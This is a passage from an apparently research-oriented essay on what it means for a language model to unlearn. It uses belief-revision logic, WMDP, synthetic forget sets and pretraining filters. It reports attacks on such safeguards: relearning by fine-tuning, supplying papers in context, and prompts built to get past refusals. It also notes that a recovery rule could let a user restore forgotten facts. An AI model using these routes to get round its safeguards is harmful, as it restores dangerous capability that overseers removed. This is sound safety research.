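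False answers can also reveal the correct one. Kim and colleagues tested their system on WMDP's multiple-choice biology questions, where random guessing would be right about 25% of the time. It chose the correct option only 0.08% of the time, though about 97% of its responses were valid options. Kim and colleagues count a lower score as better, while Li and colleagues treat 25% as the goal. Aiming for 25% seems sounder, because consistently avoiding one option can reveal that it is correct, just as giving it an unusually low probability can.

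### Knowledge that still shapes other answers

A well-chosen replacement can still leave the fact in the parameters, where it may affect other answers. Suppose a model never mentions González's old debts but recommends that a bank reject his loan application. The recommendation doesn't state the fact, so it probably falls outside Y(k), even if the debts caused it. Suppression also depends on who runs the model. Bogen and colleagues point out that an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, can't enforce a filter on its own. Whoever builds a system around it has to add one.

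The usual reply is that many people who request unlearning care only about the outputs, and Bogen and colleagues think this is often true. This argument works fairly well for copyright. They say that in the most comparable earlier cases, US courts treated intermediate copies made to generate new outputs as fair use, a defence that permits some unlicensed copying. Courts are less likely to excuse an output that is substantially similar to the original. A novelist may therefore have no claim over the outputs of a model that learned to write better dialogue from her book but never produces anything close to her text. Bogen and colleagues leave aside whether the parameters themselves count as an unlawful copy. Suppressing outputs can block more than the law requires, because current methods can't reliably distinguish a lawful parody of Spiderman from an infringing copy.

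Privacy requests vary more in whether an output target satisfies them. González wanted people who searched for his name not to find the notice, and removing a link from those results achieved that. Bogen and colleagues observe that suppression might not be a relevant remedy for someone who never consented to the use of her data. The EDPB's test for anonymity is stricter than an output target because it also covers extraction from the model itself. A loan applicant gains little if a model never mentions his debts but still relies on them when it recommends rejecting his application.

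## Defining the target as a belief to be given up

On the third reading of a request, the target is something the model believes, however anyone words it. In the loan applicant's case, the whole task is to make the model give up the belief that he has debts, along with anything it concluded from them. An engineer therefore has to consider the model's other beliefs, because the model may be able to infer the target again from them.

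### One half of changing one's mind

Hase, a visiting researcher at Stanford University, bases his standard for unlearning on the philosophical study of how people ought to change their minds. He proposes that unlearning is like giving up a belief without replacing it, as when someone who thinks a meeting is on Monday hears only that the calendar is unreliable. If they heard instead that the meeting had moved to Tuesday, they would replace the old belief with a new one.

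He asks what else should change when a model forgets who was prime minister of the United Kingdom in 2020, such as its answers about how many men have been prime minister or who was deputy prime minister that year. Boris Johnson was prime minister from 2019 to 2022. A model that forgets his whole term should be less sure how many men have held the office. Forgetting only the year 2020 would let the model keep its count, but it could then work out who was prime minister that year from the years on either side.

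The number of male prime ministers belongs in neither the forget set nor the retain set, because the model's confidence in it should fall somewhat but not collapse. Hase concludes that researchers have to move beyond forget and retain sets. He considers some of these "ripple effects" desirable but highly subjective. Some papers on model editing, the practice of changing particular facts in a trained model, take this into account, but he knows of no unlearning papers that do.

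It can be impossible for any coherent set of beliefs to satisfy both the forget set and the retain set. Suppose the forget set contains "Ana is Carla's grandmother", the retain set contains "Ana is Ben's mother" and "Ben is Carla's father", and the model must still understand the word "grandmother". The model can then satisfy both sets only by failing to draw the inference. Training may well produce such a model, which could count as a success on the output view but is a failure on the belief view, because the model still holds everything it needs to reach the forgotten conclusion in a later answer.

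### What contraction requires

The standard theory of giving up beliefs is called AGM, after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), it grew partly out of attempts to model changes in norms, such as those in legal codes. Repealing a rule is similar to giving up a belief, since the repeal is pointless if the remaining rules still imply the repealed one.

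AGM represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences, K, and assumes that K contains everything that follows logically from it, written Cn(K). Expansion, K + g, adds a sentence g and whatever follows from g and K together. Contraction, K ÷ g, removes g. Revision adds a sentence and removes whatever contradicts it, so to accept "not g" a person first contracts by g and then expands by "not g". After contraction alone, the person has no opinion on g, which is different from thinking it false. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026), a survey of the field, describes contraction as the operation for an agent that needs to "unlearn" certain beliefs.

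AGM has six basic postulates for contraction:

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K ÷ g = Cn(K ÷ g) | Whatever follows from the remaining beliefs is among them. |
| Success | If g ∉ Cn(∅), then g ∉ Cn(K ÷ g) | Unless g is a logical truth, it no longer follows from what remains. |
| Inclusion | K ÷ g ⊆ K | The removal adds no beliefs. |
| Vacuity | If g ∉ Cn(K), then K ÷ g = K | If the person never believed g, nothing changes. |
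| Extensionality | If g ↔ h ∈ Cn(∅), then K ÷ g = K ÷ h | Removing either of two logically equivalent sentences has the same result. |
| Recovery | K ⊆ (K ÷ g) + g | Adding g back restores every original belief. |

Under the vacuity postulate, a request to forget something the model never learned should leave the model unchanged, but gradient ascent would still lower the probability of the recorded answer. Under the extensionality postulate, "Ana is Carla's grandmother" and "Carla is Ana's granddaughter" count as a single target, as long as the logic includes the meanings of family words.

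### Three ways to forget one fact

The success postulate is the hardest to satisfy, because it covers everything that a person could infer. Let g be the sentence "Ana is Carla's grandmother", and suppose that the model's beliefs about the family rest on three others:

- p: Ana is Ben's mother.
- q: Ben is Carla's father.
- r: If p and q are true, then g is true.

Deleting only the target g achieves nothing, since p, q and r together still imply it. Logicians therefore look for remainders, the largest subsets that do not imply g. Adding any missing sentence back to a remainder would restore g. The remainders here are {p, q}, {p, r} and {q, r}.

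A model left with {p, q} retains both facts about Ben but lacks the rule that connects them to Carla's grandmother. With {p, r} it lacks the fact of who Carla's father is, and with {q, r} it lacks the fact of who Ben's mother is. Each option gives up one sentence and satisfies success, and logic gives no reason to prefer one. A logically closed set has more remainders than this short list, but the same problem of choice arises.

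AGM adds a selection function, which picks the remainders most worth keeping. The person then keeps only what the selected remainders have in common:

K ÷ g = the intersection of the selected remainders

If the function picks only {p, r}, the model forgets who Carla's father is. If it picks both {p, r} and {q, r} because they seem equally good, only r is left, and the model forgets both facts about Ben. If it picks all three, nothing is left. Picking several sets because none seems best therefore removes more than picking one arbitrarily. Logicians call this procedure partial meet contraction. For logically closed sets, AGM's central theorem is that the operations satisfying the six postulates are exactly the partial meet contractions, so the postulates don't determine which fact about Ben to remove.

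A more orderly way to choose is to rank beliefs by how hard they should be to give up, which Gärdenfors and Makinson called epistemic entrenchment. Laws of nature usually rank above single facts because they explain more. r also ranks high, because it comes from the meaning of "grandmother" and has a counterpart in every family. Suppose many documents name Ben as Carla's father but only one blog post names Ana as Ben's mother, so that p ranks lowest, q higher and r highest. Formally, a belief x survives the removal of g if "g or x" ranks above g. Since g has no support apart from the three sentences, it ranks only as high as the weakest of them, p. "g or q" ranks at least as high as q, which ranks above g, so q survives, and r survives for the same reason. "g or p" ranks no higher than g, so the procedure removes p, the fact that Ana is Ben's mother.

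Almeida and Casals note that AGM needs such a ranking but offers little guidance on how to get one from users, data or experts. In unlearning, the person making the request could supply part of it. Carla might explain that her father's name is on public record but his connection to Ana is private. But Ben or Ana could rank the same facts differently, and the logic does not determine whose ranking to use.

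Rott and Pagnucco (1997), in *Severe Withdrawal (and Recovery)*, explain that giving up as little as possible, which means keeping a single remainder, removes too little from a logically closed set. A person who gave up g this way and then learned that g was false would end up with an opinion on every question. For example, a closed set containing g also contains "g, or it rained in Porto on 1 May 1950" and "g, or it did not rain in Porto on 1 May 1950", because each follows from g. Together they imply g, so she can't keep both, but if she keeps as much as possible she will keep one. When she later learns that g is false, the one she kept implies an answer to whether it rained in Porto that day.

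Rott and Pagnucco argue that a person should treat equally plausible possibilities equally, even if she loses more beliefs as a result. Their alternative, severe withdrawal, keeps a belief only if it is held more firmly than the target, so removing a firmly held belief also removes every less firmly held one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this highly implausible. A scholar who believes that her car is in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest* should be able to give up either belief and keep the other. Under this rule, removing the capital of France from a language model would also remove the birthplace of every obscure poet.

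### Basic beliefs and what depends on them

A logically closed set gives "Shakespeare or Dickens wrote *Hamlet*" the same standing as "Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet*", although people believe the first only because they believe the second. Many logicians prefer to use a belief base, a list of the sentences a person holds independently, and to treat everything else as derived. A derived belief disappears automatically when it loses its support. The list of p, q and r is a belief base, and g is derived from it.

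People with identical beliefs can hold them on different grounds. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently. Bob infers the second from the first, because he believes Ms Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if the party supports it. When both learn that the party won't support it, Abe still expects Ms Smith to vote for it, but Bob expects her not to. Similarly, two language models could give the same answers about Ana's family before unlearning and rightly give different ones afterwards.

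Belief bases allow a more direct kind of contraction. A kernel for g is a minimal set of sentences that implies g, so if any one sentence is removed, the rest no longer imply g. Kernel contraction removes at least one sentence from every kernel, and an incision function specifies which ones.

In the family example, {p, q, r} is the only kernel, so removing any one of its sentences is enough. Now suppose that the model has also learned g directly from the school newsletter, and that it believes that Ana is Dan's grandmother, that Dan is Carla's full brother, and that full siblings have the same grandmothers. Then g is a kernel by itself, and the three beliefs about Dan's family form another. The model has to lose g, at least one of p, q and r, and at least one of those three beliefs. An engineer who deals with the newsletter and with Ben but overlooks Dan leaves the fact in place. Kernels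 can also overlap, so removing one sentence may break several. Nobody has a list of a real model's basic beliefs, so researchers have to find the kernels by experiment.

### When the request is a list

Most forget sets contain more than one fact, and a request to forget several facts can mean giving up at least one of them or giving up all of them. Take the request "forget that Ana is Carla's grandmother and that Ana lives in Porto". If an engineer contracts by the conjunction, the model only has to stop believing that both facts are true. A model that forgot the city but still named the grandmother would pass, though Carla presumably wants both facts removed. Logicians call giving up at least one fact choice contraction and giving up all of them package contraction. An average forget loss can obscure the difference, because the average over a long list may look good while the model still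 believes a few of the facts.

Chandler and Booth (2025), in *Parallel Belief Contraction via Order Aggregation*, explain that removing beliefs one after another doesn't work for package contraction, because different orders can leave different beliefs behind and there seems to be no principled reason to prefer one order. Contracting by the single sentence "A or B" removes both A and B, but it also removes the belief that at least one of them is true, which a person could reasonably keep. Chandler and Booth favour working out what would survive the removal of each belief separately, then keeping only what survives every removal.

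They give the example of someone who believes that two suspects, Alfred and Barry, are both guilty. If she gave up her belief in Barry's guilt, she would also stop believing in Alfred's, but she would still think that if Barry is guilty, so is Alfred. If she gave up both beliefs at once, she would lose that conditional too. Adding a fact to a forget list can therefore change the correct result of unlearning, even if the model would have lost that fact anyway.

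Keeping as many beliefs as possible is a sensible rule for someone seeking the truth, but it can defeat a privacy request. Suppose a patient asks for a model to forget that she has hepatitis and that she has HIV. A model that gives up both beliefs but keeps "she has hepatitis or HIV" satisfies package contraction and still discloses something very damaging. To prevent this, someone would have to anticipate the disjunction and add it to the list of beliefs to remove.

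### Disputes over recovery and inclusion

In *Postulates Here, Postulates Everywhere*, a survey of rules for contraction, Rocha and Wassermann describe recovery as the most disputed of the six postulates. It seems right for someone who stops believing she has a dollar in her pocket and then regains the belief. It works badly when the removed belief is more general than the beliefs lost with it. In a standard example, a man reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend tells him the book is a novel, so he gives up the belief that she had any children. Later he learns from a reliable source that she did have a child. Recovery then makes him believe again that she had both a son and a daughter, though his only source for this is the novel.

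The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes someone who believes that George is a criminal and, more specifically, a mass murderer. When she gives up the first belief, she must give up the second too. She then learns that George is a shoplifter. A shoplifter is a criminal, so under the recovery postulate she must again believe that he is a mass murderer.

In a language model, satisfying the recovery postulate would be a security flaw. For every belief x that the model gives up along with the target g, the postulate requires it to keep the conditional "if g, then x". A user who typed g into a prompt could then get back everything else the model had forgotten with it. Someone who asks for deletion therefore has good reason to want a procedure that violates recovery.

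Contraction on a belief base usually violates the recovery postulate. If "Cleopatra had a son" and "Cleopatra had a daughter" are basic beliefs, someone who gives up the belief that she had a child deletes both, and relearning that she had a child restores neither. Rocha and Wassermann identify the relevance postulate as the main substitute for recovery. It requires every discarded belief to have contributed in some way to implying the target. This protects what the model knows about Shakespeare when it forgets Carla's grandmother, without requiring that relearning the target restore anything.

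Inclusion is too strict for belief bases. Suppose a base contains only the sentence "Ana, who is Ben's mother, was born in Porto". To give up the claim that Ana is Ben's mother, the model has to delete the whole sentence, and under inclusion it cannot add "Ana was born in Porto" in its place. Rocha and Wassermann describe a weaker version, logical inclusion, which allows new sentences if they followed from the old ones.

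Booth, Chopra and colleagues, in *Belief Liberation (and Retraction)*, reject inclusion for logically closed sets as well, because a person may have disbelieved something only because of the belief she now gives up. In one of their models, she remembers everything she has heard and gives priority to the most recent information. Suppose an old document names Bea as the mother of Carla's father, and a newer one names Ana. As long as she believes the newer document, she rejects the older one. Once she drops the belief about Ana, she no longer has a reason to reject the older document, so the belief that Bea is the grandmother is "liberated" and she comes to hold it.

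Language models learn from documents that contradict each other, so something similar could easily happen in unlearning. This would blur the line between contraction and revision, because a language model that now names Bea has a new belief, that Ana is not the mother of Carla's father. Booth and colleagues' model may permit this result, since Bea's name was already in the record. That justification would not apply to a name the language model invented.

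### Can anyone say what the model should believe next?

AGM assumes a reasoner with definite beliefs. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve problems with treating language models this way, and also compares edited models with an ideal Bayesian reasoner. The paper is mainly about replacing one fact with another, but many of the problems affect unlearning too.

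One problem is that the rational response to new evidence depends on background beliefs. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle about ravens. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven", so a green apple seems to support it, which sounds absurd. How much support the apple gives depends on how many unseen objects a person thinks there are. If every raven so far was black and only one object is still unseen, discovering that it is a green apple proves that all ravens are black. If billions are unseen, the apple provides almost no support. Two people can therefore rationally draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Similarly, nobody can judge how far a model's confidence in "Ben is Carla's father" ought to fall without knowing what else it believes about the family. Hase and colleagues recommend checking the relevant background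 beliefs, for example by questioning the model or examining its internal activations. This is manageable for beliefs about an invented family but much harder for beliefs about a prime minister.

Even when the background is settled, many possible worlds may fit a change equally well. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, it could conclude that both are American, that both are Canadian, or something else. Similarly, supposing that the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street doesn't settle where he would live instead. Hase and colleagues note that claims of the form "it is not the case that X" often cause this problem. The problem is worse for beliefs on which many others depend. For example, nobody can list everything that would follow if the moon were made of cheese.

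Contraction avoids part of the problem because the model doesn't have to settle on a new address for the prime minister. It still has to distribute its probability over the alternatives, and human judges may not be able to supply the right figures. Hase and colleagues give the example of a newly discovered animal that turns out to be a vertebrate. Experts could reasonably disagree about how likely it is to be venomous, and if they fell into two camps, their average estimate would represent neither. Work on indeterministic belief change offers a more modest approach, which allows several acceptable outcomes. A test of the grandmother request could accept a model that keeps any two of p, q and r and fail one that keeps all three. This would at least catch incoherent forgetting, though it wouldn't show which coherent result the requester wanted.

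### A request is not evidence

Editing methods often give a model only a prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in", and the new answer, "London". A person would want to know who said so and why. In his talk, Hase asks why a model should trust a plain falsehood with no source, such as "Big Ben is not in London", and cites research in which models learned surprising claims more slowly. Hase and colleagues add that developers want models to resist some changes, such as fine-tuning that removes safety training. A definition of the right response therefore has to take into account who is requesting the change.

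Supplying a source would help with corrections but not with Carla's request, which gives no reason to doubt that Ana is her grandmother. A rational person who received the request would keep believing the fact and stay quiet about it, as the output view recommends. This is a serious objection to treating unlearning as *rational* belief revision.

However, the logic of contraction allows someone to give up a belief without evidence against it. Rott and Pagnucco observe that someone may suspend a belief because she would like to consider other possibilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who believes that a coin was tossed and landed heads, and who wonders whether it would have landed heads if it had been tossed. She sets aside the belief that it was tossed, and with it the belief that it landed heads, and then restores only the first. On this understanding, rationality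 governs what happens to the other beliefs once someone has decided, for whatever reason, to give up the target belief. This makes sense of Hase's proposal, but the decision to forget then has to come from outside the theory.

### Whose beliefs?

Some researchers doubt that language models have beliefs of their own. Models learn from text by huge numbers of people who disagree, so a model may be closer to a simulator that imitates different authors in different contexts. If so, an engineer might remove a fact from what one simulated author believes, but a prompt in another style could still bring it back. Others compare models to databases, which do not aim to be consistent, so any contradictions in a model would be the fault of the people who built it.

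Hase and colleagues reply that later training, which uses human ratings to reward truthful and consistent answers, pushes models towards a single view of the world. Some philosophers think this is enough for a model to have beliefs, but nobody knows how far the process has gone. If a model gives a fact in response to one wording of a question but not another, the unlearning method may be at fault. The model may also be generally inconsistent, or it may be imitating its sources.

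Evidence is mixed on whether language models reason consistently when they revise beliefs. *AGM-Bench* tests whether seven models follow AGM-style postulates on 2,400 synthetic problems that introduce new information. The models nearly always accepted the new information and avoided contradictions, but they also dropped unrelated beliefs. Over a series of changes, they kept claims they should have retracted. Models trained to reason at length, such as o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did better on single changes but deteriorated faster over a series. The benchmark tests responses to new information rather than unlearning, but deletion requests also arrive one after another.

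A model could have beliefs but no mechanism for revising them. Pretraining uses a fixed body of text, so it doesn't require a model to revise its beliefs as the world changes. Hase and colleagues therefore question why a few training steps that alter the probability of one answer should amount to a rational update. However, they mention that in some fine-tuning experiments, models relied more heavily on sources that had proved informative. This suggests that models may already have some ability to weigh evidence, though existing editing methods aren't designed to use it.

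### Two ways to be uncertain

In AGM, a person either believes a sentence or doesn't, so contraction is all or nothing. For language models, Hase describes the aim as lowering confidence in a claim to "a state of appropriate uncertainty". But a model can express uncertainty in two ways. When asked whether Beyoncé's last album is *Cowboy Carter*, it may answer "Yes" with a probability of 95%, or "Yes, I am 95% sure of it" with a probability of 100%.

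An engineer may change the probability of a model's answer without changing the confidence the model expresses in words, or the reverse. Suppose training lowers the probability of "Ana" from 0.9 to 0.05. When the model still gives her name, it may add that it is certain. Another model might always answer "Ana, but I'm only guessing". It expresses doubt, but a test of its probabilities would show none, and its answer still reveals the name.

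Hase and colleagues argue that choosing one of the two as the official measure won't solve this, because nobody knows which one reflects what a model believes. Models that have only been pretrained may express uncertainty mainly through probabilities, and models trained on human ratings mainly through words. Researchers can measure both, and can also sample many answers to see how much their meanings vary. But if the measures disagree, researchers have no independent record of the model's beliefs to check them against.

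### How much reasoning is enough

Perfectly rational contraction may also be impossible to carry out. AGM's belief sets are usually infinite, and Almeida and Casals report that its revision operations are co-NP-complete, so no known algorithm handles every case efficiently as the number of beliefs grows. The philosopher Isaac Levi defends the theory by arguing that a belief set describes what a person is committed to believing, whether or not she has worked it out. On this view, the theory sets a standard that real reasoners only approach.

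Hase makes the standard more modest by replacing AGM's logically omniscient reasoner with a boundedly rational one, who works out some of the consequences of a change and then stops. Hase and colleagues point out that people do this all the time. Someone who notices something puzzling thinks about it for a while and then moves on, which is reasonable because she could use the time for other goals. They suggest that comparisons of editing methods should control for how much computation each one uses.

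Bounded rationality makes the proposal more practical but leaves the target less precise, because someone has to decide where the reasoning may stop. A model might lose the short inference through Ben and keep a much longer one through cousins, addresses and school records. For Carla, the bound that matters is the reasoning ability of whoever is looking for the fact. Losing the short inference may be enough if she is worried about her neighbours, who are unlikely to piece together the longer one, but not if she is worried about an investigator who can ask the model hundreds of questions and give the answers to a second model that reasons better.

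## Defining the target as a subject area or capability

People who worry about dangerous uses of AI are mainly concerned with the persistent investigator. They want a model that can't help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid, however that person asks and whatever other tools they have. On this fourth reading, the target is a subject area or the ability to apply knowledge from it.

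The case for such a broad target is that narrower ones miss the danger. Help with a weapon could come from a journal article, a forum post or the model's own reasoning, in wording that nobody has written down, so no list of documents or forbidden sentences would cover it. The people who want the knowledge removed often can't list it either, because they don't know some of the dangerous facts and writing down the others would create a manual. Unlike Carla, who can name the fact she wants forgotten, a biosecurity expert can only describe a kind of harm, give examples and hope that the unlearning generalises.

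### From a threat to a collection of documents

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) turned one such worry into a dataset. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, and papers such as *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still use its documents as a forget set.

Academics and technical consultants first described the threat by setting out the stages of an attack in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. In biology, for instance, an attacker would plan, design an agent, build it and test it. The target includes only knowledge that helps at some stage. But the description can't cover threats that the experts didn't foresee, and they left out some areas of biology because naming them in public might do harm.

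The experts then wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions for the first version, at a cost of more than $200,000. They avoided the most dangerous knowledge and asked about its precursors, its components and closely related topics. They also favoured knowledge that mainly helps attackers, because a model that forgot safety procedures would be less useful to defenders. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the team dropped any that seemed too sensitive to publish. Anyone can run the resulting test, but it does not directly measure whether a model has the most dangerous knowledge. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model could score well by recalling facts it cannot combine into a workable plan.

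An algorithm needs text to train on, so the team next built a forget set. For biology, they used the research papers behind the questions. A paper about a dangerous technique also contains plenty of ordinary biology, which goes into the forget set too. For cybersecurity, they searched the code-sharing site GitHub for certain keywords, had a language model rate each passage from 0 to 10 for detailed offensive content, and kept those that scored at least 9. What counted as dangerous therefore depended on the prompt and the cut-off score. For chemistry, the team used the questions only to measure knowledge, because they weren't sure that removing it would be worth the loss of general ability.

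Finally, they had to choose a retain set, the text representing what the model should keep. They collected general biology papers and texts on ordinary computing, but their unlearning method worked better when the retain set was very unlike the forget set. They therefore used Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and nothing in the retain set distinguished dangerous virology from the virology taught to students.

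The results reflect that choice. The method, CUT, was a forerunner of RMU. Li and colleagues tested it on WMDP and on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, and random guessing would give 25%.

| Test | Zephyr-7B, before and after | Yi-34B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 65.5 → 29.3 | 76.3 → 30.9 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 42.9 → 24.9 | 45.8 → 29.2 |
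| College biology | 65.3 → 64.6 | 88.2 → 81.9 |
| Virology | 52.4 → 22.9 | 56.6 → 27.7 |
| Computer security | 63.0 → 50.0 | 84.0 → 46.0 |
| All of MMLU | 58.5 → 57.0 | 72.9 → 69.0 |

Both models kept most of their accuracy in college biology but fell to about the level of guessing in virology. Li and colleagues count the virology loss as removing too much.

They also tried the method on school and university subjects, using openly licensed textbooks as forget sets. Unlearning physics cut one model's physics score from 38.8% to 22.2% and barely affected its mathematics score. Unlearning law cut the law score from 56.7% to 22.9%, but the score for jurisprudence, which the model was supposed to retain, also fell, from 71.3% to 32.4%. Many lawyers would say that jurisprudence is part of law. By their definition, the model forgot the requested subject, and the mistake was to classify jurisprudence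 as material to keep.

### Forget sets written by a language model

Few organisations can spend $200,000 on each subject they want a model to forget. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that needs only the subject's name from the engineer. GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial language model, divides the subject into 10 parts and lists 20 points for each part at each of four levels, from elementary school to PhD. It then writes five textbook-style chapters on each of the 800 points. A program splits the chapters into sentences, and the longest 20,000 become the forget set.

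To compare this with other forget sets, Zhu and colleagues applied three unlearning methods to two models and gave each result a combined score:

score = ½ · (percentage fall in accuracy on the target) + ½ · (average percentage change in general ability)

On biosecurity, WMDP's expert-selected papers scored higher than the textbook set in five of the six runs. On cybersecurity, they scored higher in four, three of them by less than a point. The textbook set did best on Harry Potter, where it scored higher than excerpts from the novels in all six runs. Two of those six results are doubtful because the published table lists the same component scores for both datasets but different combined scores.

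Zhu and colleagues describe their forget sets as comparable to the experts' work, which seems fair for cybersecurity but generous for biosecurity. When they applied RMU to a Llama model, its accuracy on the hazardous biology questions fell from 71.0% to 27.8% with the experts' papers, but only to 49.2% with the textbook set. The gap looks smaller in the combined score because the textbook set did less damage to general ability, but a safety team would probably not accept weaker removal in return.

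The textbook set's success with Harry Potter may be partly due to its variety. When Zhu and colleagues skipped the steps that divide the subject and set the reading levels, the text became more repetitive and the average score for Harry Potter dropped from 28.1 to 21.7. Biosecurity scores also fell, but cybersecurity scores hardly changed. A textbook may also be a better source of facts than a novel because it states plainly who a character is, which a novel may take hundreds of pages to reveal.

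This approach leaves out the description of the threat. "Biosecurity" covers both biological attacks and protection against them, and the procedure doesn't instruct GPT-4o-mini to exclude the protective material. Chapters for schoolchildren presumably contain much of the general biology that Li and colleagues wanted to keep. The evidence that this causes extra damage is mixed. With one unlearning method, a Mistral model's college biology score fell from 72.9% to 56.7% after training on the textbook set, but only to 69.7% with the experts' papers. The Llama model scored higher with the textbook set (73.4%) than with the papers (57.6%).

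### Whole domains and single statements

The engineer also needs to know whether a request names a subject or a statement, since the two call for different data. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *From Domains to Instances*, separate domain-level requests, such as everything about Harry Potter, from instance-level requests, such as the statement "Ron is 16 years old". In both cases they distinguish a "real" forget set, made up of the matching texts in the training data, from an "ideal" one:

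ideal set = real set + every text x′ outside the training data that is equivalent in meaning to some text x in the real set

They list paraphrases and logical entailments as examples of equivalent texts. Including paraphrases brings the target much closer to what most people mean when they ask a model to forget something. If Carla asks a model to forget that Ana is her grandmother, the ideal set also includes "Carla is Ana's granddaughter", even if no one has ever published that sentence.

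Entailments are more awkward because they run in one direction. "Ana is Carla's grandmother" entails that Ana has a child and that Carla has a grandmother, and Carla presumably doesn't want the model to forget either. The definition also considers each text separately, so it doesn't cover conclusions that follow only from two texts together. For example, if one text says that Ana is Ben's mother and another says that Ben is Carla's father, together they entail that Ana is Carla's grandmother. In practice, the procedure for single statements generates only rewordings, which avoids the first problem but not the second.

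To build a forget set for a whole subject, Xu and colleagues have the target model write the examples, arguing that they should match that model's knowledge. Their system, BiForget, prompts the model for topics and characters, then for passages about them. It also uses prompts designed to get past the model's refusals, and looks for question-and-answer pairs to which the model assigns unusually high probability, which suggests memorisation. It stops when new passages add little variety.

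Xu and colleagues compared the three kinds of forget set on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the unlearning methods RMU, ELM and OBLIVIATE. Before unlearning, the model answered 71.1% of the WMDP biology questions and 47.2% of the cybersecurity questions correctly, and lower scores afterward mean more forgetting.

| Method and subject | Experts' documents | Textbook set | Model's own passages |
|---|---|---|---|
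| RMU, biology | 28.4 | 33.0 | 26.5 |
| ELM, biology | 32.2 | 60.2 | 29.3 |
| OBLIVIATE, biology | 32.1 | 59.2 | 24.4 |
| RMU, cybersecurity | 26.3 | 27.2 | 28.6 |
| ELM, cybersecurity | 27.1 | 45.3 | 33.9 |
| OBLIVIATE, cybersecurity | 25.7 | 28.0 | 26.5 |

For biology, the passages the model wrote worked best, with well under half as much text as the experts' set. For cybersecurity, the experts' documents worked better every time. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the model's weak grasp of cybersecurity, which made its passages a poor guide to the subject. This is a limitation for safety work, because a model that describes a subject badly may still contain scattered information about it that an attacker could use.

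These figures also conflict with the earlier ones from Zhu and colleagues, who applied ELM to the same Llama model. In their tests, biology accuracy fell to 45.0% with the textbook set and 56.7% with the experts' papers. Xu and colleagues report the reverse order, with 60.2% for the textbook set and 32.2% for the papers. The two teams probably tuned the method differently. If so, neither comparison shows which forget set describes biosecurity better, because changing the settings can affect the results more than changing the data.

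Rewording also helped with single statements, though unevenly. On the TOFU task of forgetting two invented authors, Xu and colleagues added paraphrases to the forget set and repeated the statistical test comparing the unlearned model with one that had never seen those authors. The p-value improved from 0.08 to 0.92 with OBLIVIATE, but by only 0.02 to 0.13 with four other methods. General ability hardly changed.

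### A filter as a definition of the subject

A developer can also keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. This isn't unlearning, but it still requires a rule that separates dangerous documents from harmless ones. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, built such a rule from WMDP. A language model extracted key terms from the 24,453 papers in WMDP's biology forget set, and a program flagged any training document that contained at least two of those terms. In one version of the filter, a second, smaller model then selected which flagged documents to remove. It was trained on examples that experts had labelled as hazardous or as general biology.

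The word list alone removed 8.4% of the documents from the main training data and 9.4% from a smaller collection used in the final phase. When the second model checked the flagged documents in that smaller collection, it classified nearly half of them as harmless, which reduced the share of the collection removed to 5.0%. This suggests how crude a definition by vocabulary can be. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little.

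O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the filtered data. On a version of the biology test that hides the answer options, these models did no better than chance, and their general abilities showed no visible decline. The models also resisted relearning the removed material through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of WMDP's biology papers, whereas attackers can usually reverse other safeguards within a few hundred steps. On the data view of unlearning, each filtered model is the reference model for whatever its filter removed, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest using their models to study unlearning.

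However, they say they don't try to solve the problem of where to draw the boundary, and they adopt WMDP's biology questions as their target. The word list, the attack data and the main test of success also come from WMDP, so the experiment is strong evidence that a filter can enforce a given description but very little evidence that the description is right. Their test of harmless biology leaves out virology because virology overlaps with WMDP, although Li and colleagues had counted the loss of virology as damage.

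Companies have disclosed less about their own filters. O'Brien and colleagues noted in August 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and other developers had mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data, but that none had said precisely what they removed, how much they removed, or how they judged the result. Without those details, outsiders can't tell what the companies' targets were.

Filtering also seems to suit some targets better than others. Other researchers have removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate into harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works better on knowledge than on tendencies. To answer a technical question, a model needs precise information that comes from a small share of documents, but it can be rude without any special knowledge.

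A model that lacks knowledge of a subject may also still be able to answer questions about it when given the relevant text. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions from the abstracts of biology papers and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models answered well, because they could still read and reason about text that they had never learned. Filtering therefore succeeded if the target is knowledge stored in the parameters, but if the target is the ability to help, a search tool may restore much of what filtering removed. Circuit breaking, a further technique that scrambles a model's activations when it processes dangerous text, prevented the models from using the abstracts in this way. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the abstracts.

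O'Brien and colleagues add that someone with a search tool could read the papers without the model, so the model may contribute little in such cases. This argument is weaker if the person needs the model's help to understand the papers. They also see an advantage for companies that keep their model's parameters private, because these companies could connect a filtered model to a restricted database for trusted users only.

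### Harmless facts that combine into a harmful ability

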